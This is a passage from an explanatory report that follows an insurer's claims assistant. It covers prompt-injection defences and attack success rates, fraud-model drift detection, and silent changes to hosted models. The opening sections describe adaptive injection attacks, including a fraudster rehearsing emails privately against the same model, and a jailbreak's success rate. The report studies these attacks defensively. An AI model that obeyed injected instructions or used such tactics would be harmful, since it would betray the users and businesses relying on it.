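StruQ uses a program to delete imitation markers according to a fixed rule, which an attacker can't get around by rewording an email. But the model has only learned from examples how to treat the text between the markers, so unfamiliar text may still change its output.

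Some of the same researchers changed the training method in SecAlign, also from 2024. They paired each input containing an injection with a good answer that followed the developer's instruction and a bad one that followed the injected instruction. Training raised the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one, so the model learned what to avoid as well as what to produce. Optimised attacks succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time on each of the five models tested, and the models remained about as useful as before for ordinary work.

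In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Developers have since brought stronger attacks into training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses so that the company could correct them before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which could no longer measure improvement.

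### Current attack success rates

The newest models resist injection far better than those of a year or two ago, but the results vary greatly between settings. Anthropic reports these results in the system cards it publishes with new models. Many of the figures come from a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan that measures whether at least one of several indirect injections succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test of browser agents from the same card, and VentureBeat reports figures from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6.

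| Model | Test conditions | Success on one attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% overall | Not given |
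| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% within 200 |

The three rows for Opus 4.6 are all for the same model. An insurer that read only the coding result might think the problem was solved, but if its assistant operated ordinary office software through a screen, its risk would be closer to that shown in the last two rows. The zero for Opus 5 comes from a fixed set of scenarios and Anthropic's own browser software, so it does not rule out a successful attack outside that set.

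Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that favours its own models. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.3 per cent within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An insurer that ran such a model on its own server might gain control over updates but lose much of the resistance to injection.

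### A small rate over many attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would lower that probability to about 18 per cent. Keeping it below 1 per cent would require a model that failed only about once in 20,000 attempts.

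Real attempts are not independent, and published success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 per cent for one strong attack, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 per cent rate would rise to about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent.

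A likely reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios, and attacks succeed half the time in one of them but never in the other 49. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1 per cent. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in only that one, which is a rate of 2 per cent rather than 87. An insurer whose claims process resembled the weak scenario would still be highly vulnerable.

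An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. The fraudster could rent the same model, imitate the insurer's system prompt, discard hundreds of failed wordings in private, and send the insurer only the most promising email. If the fraudster experiments on the live system instead, failed tool requests may leave traces. David C recommends logging these requests so that the insurer can notice an attack in preparation.

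This arithmetic doesn't apply to a parameterised query. The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the surname, so the 200th malicious surname has no better chance of succeeding than the first. An attacker has to find a query that the programmers forgot to parameterise or a bug in the database software, and a programmer can then fix either.

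## What is model drift, and how is it detected?

A fraud model can start giving wrong answers over time because its weights summarise old claims, whereas a correctly parameterised query will be as safe in ten years as it is today. This can happen even when the model runs on the insurer's own server, where no provider can change it.

### Three kinds of change

Let X stand for the fields of a claim and Y for the correct answer, honest or fraudulent. At time t, claims follow a joint distribution, P_t(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of fields and answer. It splits into two factors:

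P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X) P_t(Y|X)

The first factor is how common each kind of claim is. The fraud model estimates the second, which is the probability of each answer given a claim's fields.

Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. After a hailstorm, the insurer receives many more claims for dented roofs, but a given claim is as likely to be honest as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. If garages raise their prices, a £900 windscreen bill that once suggested fraud becomes normal, so the same claim should get a lower fraud score.

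Data drift can raise the error rate on its own, because a model usually handles some claims better than others. Suppose the fraud model errs on 1 per cent of collision and windscreen claims and 4 per cent of theft claims. If 50 per cent of claims are for collisions, 30 per cent for windscreens and 20 per cent for thefts, the overall error rate is 1.6 per cent. If collisions fall to 30 per cent and thefts rise to 40, the overall rate rises to 2.2 per cent, although the rate for each type is unchanged.

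The frequency of outcomes, P(Y), can also change. In a recession, customers of every kind might submit more false claims, raising the overall fraud rate from 2 to 4 per cent. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) derives P(Y) by splitting the same joint distribution the other way, into P(Y) and P(X|Y). If false claims look the same as before, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of fraud roughly double for every claim, so one that the model rightly scored at 10 per cent should now score about 18. The model still ranks claims in the right order, but its scores are too low.

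Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which includes what this report calls data drift. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift and list several conflicting definitions of its supposed opposite, "virtual" drift.

Drift also varies in speed. A new law can change insurance claims overnight, repair prices rise gradually over years, and some accidents become more common every winter. A single unusual claim is an outlier rather than drift, so a detector that reacts to outliers will raise false alarms.

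### Comparing old and new inputs

The cheapest check needs only the incoming claims. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group when they built the model (p) with the share now (q):

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

For the change in claim types described above, the calculation is:

| Claim type | Share at training (p) | Share now (q) | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
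|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Windscreen | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Theft | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a fall in one group can't cancel a rise in another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in the index, which is that the result is infinite if a group is empty in either period.

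Most users interpret the index with thresholds that Lewis published in 1994. Below 0.10 they take no action, between 0.10 and 0.25 they investigate, and above 0.25 they consider rebuilding the model. At 0.24, the insurer would investigate. But *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, gives a rule of thumb that any value above 0.2 is a "significant change", which would put the same claims in the top category.

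Neither rule takes sample size into account. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) explains that when nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean is one less than the number of groups. With ten groups and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18. In the paper's simulations with ten groups and no real change, 24 per cent of samples of 50 cases crossed the 0.25 threshold, compared with almost none of the samples of 200 cases.

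Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1. Only 0.03 per cent of samples of 500 with ten groups exceeded 0.25, which they count as a failure to detect change. That seems a little harsh, since 0.1 is only the bottom of Lewis's range for investigation. But I agree with their broader complaint, shared by Yurdakul (2018) in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, that people use the thresholds without knowing how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Potgieter and colleagues suggest first choosing a tolerable shift, such as five percentage points in any category, and then testing whether the change exceeds it.

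With three groups and 1,000 claims, chance would produce an index of only about 0.002. The insurer can be confident that its 0.24 reflects a real change, but the index doesn't measure whether the change matters.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits quantities with a natural order, such as the amount claimed. For every amount, it compares the share of old claims at or below that amount with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap as its statistic. If 60 per cent of old claims and 45 per cent of new ones were for £1,000 or less, and no other amount gave a wider gap, the statistic would be 0.15. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the distribution had not changed.

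With enough data, this test detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50 to 50.5 per cent in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15 per cent, so the test rejects the hypothesis of stability, but the PSI is only about 0.0001. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but no result was operationally meaningful.

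Even a large shift in an input may do little harm. *CredWise* (2026) used loan data from LendingClub, a US lending platform, to compare applicants from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The index for one input, the share of available credit that a borrower was using, rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The paper cautions that this does not establish that the model got worse. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no evidence of a large change in the relation between inputs and outcomes in LendingClub data. However, the relation was weak to begin with, so a subtle change would have been hard to see.

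An input can also shift because of how an organisation records it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that drops after recent enquiries. If a new lender looks up everybody for a marketing campaign, every customer appears riskier. The insurer might have a similar problem if a new web form left the age of the policy blank. The insurer should then repair the form, because retraining would only teach the model to work with bad data.

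### An index of zero

Now suppose the claim types stay at exactly 50, 30 and 20 per cent, which makes every term in the index zero. The insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, including 3,000 for windscreens. When it trained the model, 1 per cent of windscreen claims were fraudulent. The model learned to give them low scores, and staff pay them without checking.

The fraud rate among windscreen claims then rises to 10 per cent. The model used to miss 30 of these frauds a month and now misses 300, but the index is still zero.

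The insurer could also calculate an index for every other field. This would help if the new false claims were for unusual amounts or came from new policies, but not if they looked like honest ones. Gama and colleagues note that P(Y|X) can change while P(X) stays the same, so any comparison of inputs can miss concept drift.

### Monitoring errors

A more direct method compares the model's answers with the correct ones, which machine-learning researchers call labels. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, tracks the error rate e over n claims and calculates its standard error, s = √(e(1−e)/n), which measures how much e would vary by chance. DDM stores the values of e and s from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored error rate by two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the system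 starts building a new model at the warning and switches to it if drift follows.

DDM averages over all results since the last drift, and *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that this can make it insensitive over long periods. Suppose a model errs on 2 per cent of claims until the rate suddenly doubles. If that happens after 1,000 claims, DDM needs roughly another 900 to detect the drift, ignoring chance variation. If it happens after 100,000, DDM needs about 4,600 more, because the longer record of earlier results dilutes the new errors.

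*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which detects drift without requiring users to guess how fast the world will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than a threshold, it reports drift and drops the older results. While the error rate is stable, the window grows and the estimate of that rate becomes more precise. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. But the threshold allows for the worst case of random variation, so ADWIN may take a long time to detect a modest rise in errors.

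### Waiting for the correct answers

DDM and ADWIN both assume that labels arrive promptly. In fraud detection, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, labels typically arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, so neither method works in its original form. Lenders may wait longer. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to wait 12 months to compare predicted with actual defaults. If the insurer's labels took three months, about 900 fraudulent windscreen claims would get through before the first month's errors became visible.

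*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delayed labels affect drift detection in a simulated mental-health classifier. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. An error detector with instant labels fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it fired several steps later, and with labels a month late, it never fired during the test. The last result is partly due to the test's short length of about 34 days.

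The insurer will never get some labels, because staff don't investigate most low-scoring claims. Its records would show the 300 missed frauds as honest claims, so the measured error rate might not change. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores. Among 300 randomly chosen windscreen claims, investigators would expect to find about three frauds at the old rate and 30 at the new one. They would have to spend most of their time on honest claims.

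Another approach, Confidence-Based Performance Estimation from the monitoring company NannyML, estimates performance from the model's own scores, treating each score as a true probability. If the model passes 100 claims with scores of 0.01, the method estimates that one of them is fraudulent. If fraud rises to 10 per cent while the scores stay at 0.01, the estimate is still one. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that under concept drift such estimates typically overstate a model's performance.

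### How much do models deteriorate in practice?

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues found that 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset deteriorated with age. They applied four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather records. For each combination, they repeatedly trained the model on one year of data, then tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date.

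Vela and colleagues simulated these deployments on historical data, so 91 per cent is not the failure rate of models in service. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for pathology departments, gives the same caution about its field. Some models in the simulations stayed accurate for years on drifting data. On one dataset, a neural network failed abruptly after performing well for a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone is a poor reason to retrain.

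Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration introduced in 2019 to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The agency had trained it on records from 2016. The researchers applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans and compared its scores with outcomes from 2017 to 2021.

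The model flagged roughly the top tenth of patients as high-risk. The share of these patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. An administrator who monitored only accuracy would have missed this change. Overall accuracy was 89.9 per cent in both the first and the last year, because the model lost about as many correct alarms as it gained correct all-clears.

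Most of this decline probably came from outcomes becoming less frequent. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, while the model continued to flag a tenth of patients. It found about 48 per cent of the true cases at both the start and the end of the study. Kolla and colleagues saw no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people used hospitals. They did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had also changed.

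*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use on real records and found a slower decline. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random child who needs admission above a random child who doesn't. Without retraining, AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The mismatch between predicted and actual admission rates grew much more, from 2.73 to 10.6 on the study's scale, and the model increasingly underestimated the risk for the children it rated most likely to need admission. With weekly retraining, AUROC in 2024 was 0.838 and the mismatch was 1.78. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly.

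Retraining helped less for the fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). Over four successive periods, the F1 score of a model that was not retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model flags. Retrained models scored 6.4 to 9.5 per cent higher than that model, but their scores also fell. The best F1 score in the last period was 0.22, from a model trained on the third period rather than the fourth.

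### When retraining makes matters worse

Newer training data is not always better. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors became more seasonal and peaked higher. A longer history would cover more seasons but also include more outdated records. Vela and colleagues list other risks of retraining, such as a model losing what it learned earlier or changing with the random numbers used in training. They report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have avoided automatic retraining for such reasons.

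Retraining a model on wrong labels can reinforce its mistakes. If the insurer retrained its model on recent claims and labelled every uninvestigated one as honest, the 300 frauds missed each month would enter the training data as honest windscreen claims, and the new model would be more likely than the old one to miss similar frauds.

A model can also make its own labels misleading by working well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, some of them recover, and the model then appears to have exaggerated the risk. The insurer might see the same effect if dishonest customers withdrew their claims as soon as an investigator called. Retraining on those records could lead the model to classify suspicious claims as safe. *When accurate prediction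 models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model's ability to separate cases may worsen because its use helps people, while a harmful model's performance can remain stable.

Retraining less often also has drawbacks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that could retrain a model, alert a person or restore an earlier version. In all five data streams where the researchers could check, the system retrained fewer times than a simpler one before they introduced drift. But it matched or beat the simpler system's overall results in only one of the five. Getting labels faster improved its results on some streams and made them much worse on another, so the best policy seems to depend on the data.

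Kolla and colleagues recommend retraining for large, lasting changes and recalibration for small, frequent ones. Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing its weights. In the recession example, the insurer could double the odds in every score, which would keep the claims in the same order. Recalibration would not help with the windscreen frauds, because the model has learned the wrong thing about one type of claim. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the cause before deciding whether to retrain. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, writes that US and European authorities stress continued monitoring of medical models but do not specify how to detect drift.

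### Drift and software exploits

The six points of comparison separate drift from a software exploit almost completely:

| Question | Model drift | Software exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Changes in customers, prices or procedures, usually without an attacker | An attacker who uses a flaw in the code |
| Access | None | A way to reach the flawed program |
| Harm | Mainly reliability | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |
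| Reproduction | An old claim gets the same score, but only new labels show that the score is now wrong | The same input usually works again on the same version |
| Detection | Statistics over many cases, often months late | Sometimes a crash, a log entry or a known attack pattern |
| Repair | Recalibration or retraining, until the next change | Corrected code removes the flaw |

The windscreen losses could not be traced to a flawed line of code or the date an intruder first used it, as an exploit might be. The fraud model's program runs correctly, its weights match the trusted copy, and each low score was reasonable given the claims it learned from. Drift also often builds up gradually, so the insurer may have to decide how much worse the model can get before it becomes unacceptable.

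Retraining is only a temporary fix, so the insurer has to keep paying for investigations that produce new labels. It also has to test each new version, which may correct the old mistakes but make new ones.

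## Can a hosted model change without its users knowing?

The insurer decides when to retrain its fraud model, but it does not control when the provider changes the hosted model behind its claims assistant. Researchers have detected such changes from outside, and providers have admitted to some of them.

### What a model name refers to

The name in the insurer's request selects a whole system, and the provider can change any layer of it:

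| Layer | What the provider might do | Possible effect on the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model further or substitute another | It judges the same email differently |
| Numerical precision | Store each weight in fewer bits to save money (quantisation) | Close decisions go the other way |
| Serving software | Install new code for calculating or choosing tokens | A wrong token appears in an account number |
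| Routing | Send some requests to different servers | Only some claims get worse answers |
| System prompt | Add an instruction to be brief | Replies leave out the reasons for a refusal |
| Default settings | Reduce how long the model reasons before it answers | Complicated claims go wrong more often |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds safety filters and several other parts to this list. The provider's own system prompt matters mainly in finished products such as chatbots, because a business that reaches a model through an application programming interface (API) usually writes its own. Changes to the provider's prompt can also be sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed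 two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same if that name is an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in 19 months. DeepSeek announced those releases, so a customer who read the notes would have known about them.

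Some specialists would not call any of this drift. In data drift and concept drift, the world changes while the model stays the same, but here the model changes and the claims may be the same as before. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) uses that word for the damage that unannounced updates do to a model's functions, formatting and safety limits, although it also uses the term "behavioral drift". A regression starts with a specific change on a certain date, so the provider can reverse it, whereas nobody can reverse a rise in garage prices. But the insurer sees neither the change nor the date, and may know only that its assistant has become worse.

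### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime, with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

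The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version of GPT-4 usually wrote it out, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged four characters and called almost every number composite, which was right half the time because half the numbers in the test were prime. The change was therefore not simply a decline in arithmetic ability.

Another result is closer to the insurer's problem, because the insurer's connecting program can only use a payment request in the expected format. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only computer code and submitted its answers directly to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52 to 10 per cent with the June version, which had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70 per cent passed. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but a customer's software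 that expected only code would have rejected most of its answers.

The update also changed GPT-4's security. A well-known jailbreak got direct answers to 78 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 31 per cent in June. The same jailbreak still worked 96 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5.

Both models are long obsolete. OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions separately, so the study shows how much one release can differ from the next, but not that a provider secretly changed a version it had promised to keep fixed.

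### Separating change from chance

Sampling makes even an unaltered model's answers vary, though a customer can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software should always choose the most probable token. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models' answers still vary at that setting.

The main reason the same model can answer the same prompt differently, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process customers' requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round after each addition, the order can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding the result to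 100 gives 101. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selects, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues measured how much the answers varied when they ran the same version of a model twice. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27 per cent of the opinion-survey questions between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8 per cent of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0 per cent, so chance could explain only a small part of the change between versions.

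The insurer could make the same comparison with 200 saved claims, for which the assistant either requests a payment or refers the case to a clerk. Some invented results:

| Comparison | Claims with different decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March version, run twice | 6 | 3% |
| May version, run twice | 10 | 5% |
| March version against May version | 28 | 14% |

If the versions behaved alike, the third row should be within about three claims of the average of the first two rows, which is eight. The third row has 28, far outside that range.

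The average is the right baseline because the expected excess over it is zero if the two versions are equally likely to pay each claim, and positive otherwise. Let p be the probability that the March version pays a given claim, and q the probability that the May version does. Two runs of the March version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the May version with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². For a claim that the March version pays nine times in ten and the May version five times in ten, the expected excess is 0.4², or 16 percentage points.

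An excess shows that the assistant has changed, but not whether it has become worse. If 15 of the 28 changed decisions were corrections and 13 were new mistakes, accuracy would rise by one percentage point even though many customers received a different answer. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a US medical exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed.

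The insurer should compare the model's decisions rather than its wording. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), a small study by one author, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, at temperature 0. The number of differently worded answers averaged 24 per cent of the number of runs, but many of those answers may have been harmless paraphrases.

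Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes far more tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks whether a rise in harmful answers from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent would reflect a real change in the model. Chance could easily produce that gap with 1,000 independent answers from each version (four harmful answers against nine), but would almost never produce it with 10,000 (40 against 90). Kaplan recommends a null test, which means sampling one unchanged model twice and checking that the measured difference is close to zero.

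Kaplan then trained two small open models on harmful advice to see what such tests would detect. The damage appeared in particular kinds of behaviour, and an overall score would not have shown it. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the same is true of large hosted models, which Kaplan did not test, a provider that switched off reasoning by default could expose a fault that earlier tests had not detected.

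The insurer has to do its repeated runs of the March version in March, because once the provider has replaced that version, nobody outside the provider can measure how often it gave different answers to the same input.

### Monitoring from outside

Running 200 claims several times a day would cost money, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some providers return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They repeat this many times, average the results for each token, and compare the averages from two periods.

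Log probabilities also fluctuate from one request to the next. To allow for this, the researchers pool the readings from both periods, divide them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random division gives a gap as large as the one between the two periods. If random divisions almost never do, the researchers conclude that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the model's written answers.

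Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They used a stricter rule here. They flagged a change only if the average log probability moved by more than 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and the move was far outside the endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

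All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, but companies that host these models supplied about four-fifths of the endpoints in the sample. Customers might expect open-weight models to be the most stable, since anyone can download the original weights.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and at least one detection seems to have been a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

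In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then returns only one of them. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

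If either method raised an alarm, the insurer would have reason to rerun the saved claims to see whether any decisions had changed. The alarm alone would not show this, because the model's reply to the letter "x" can change without affecting decisions on windscreen claims.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall studied whether customers could learn about changes to models from what companies publish. They scored nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety tests. They also examined seven companies that host models, such as Amazon and Together AI. The developers averaged 44 per cent of the available points.

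All nine developers offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented how to select a fixed snapshot, and only two published a central list of what each alias currently pointed to. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety tests. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not explain how these names correspond to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot customers could select. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the figures in that report are the highest from several internal versions.

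A model with the same name can also behave differently at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the numerical precision at which it ran each model. An insurer that moved its assistant from one host to another could therefore change the assistant's behaviour without choosing a new model.

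These scores measure disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company changed anything in secret. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not score the companies independently. The researchers had only limited access to Meta's API.

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had contract terms that might discourage outside testing. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five prohibit using the service to compete with them, which seems unlikely to stop an insurer from checking its own assistant but could deter researchers who compare models.

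### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Outside monitoring can reveal that something changed but seldom what it was. Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when users complained that its Claude models had become worse. Outsiders can't check the internal records behind these accounts, but both describe the company's mistakes in unusual detail.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. On 5 August, the company's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had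 at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic identified the cause and reversed the change on 2 September.

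The third fault was a compiler bug that a workaround had hidden since December 2024. That month, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, believing it was no longer necessary. This exposed the compiler bug, which affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The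 company reversed the change and switched to an exact method.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests before a change, and releases it to a small group first. Those tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The results were also noisy. A score of 90 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions varies by about one point through chance alone. At the initial rate of misrouting, about eight of those questions would go to the wrong servers, and even if half of them were answered wrongly as a result, the score would fall by only about 0.4 points.

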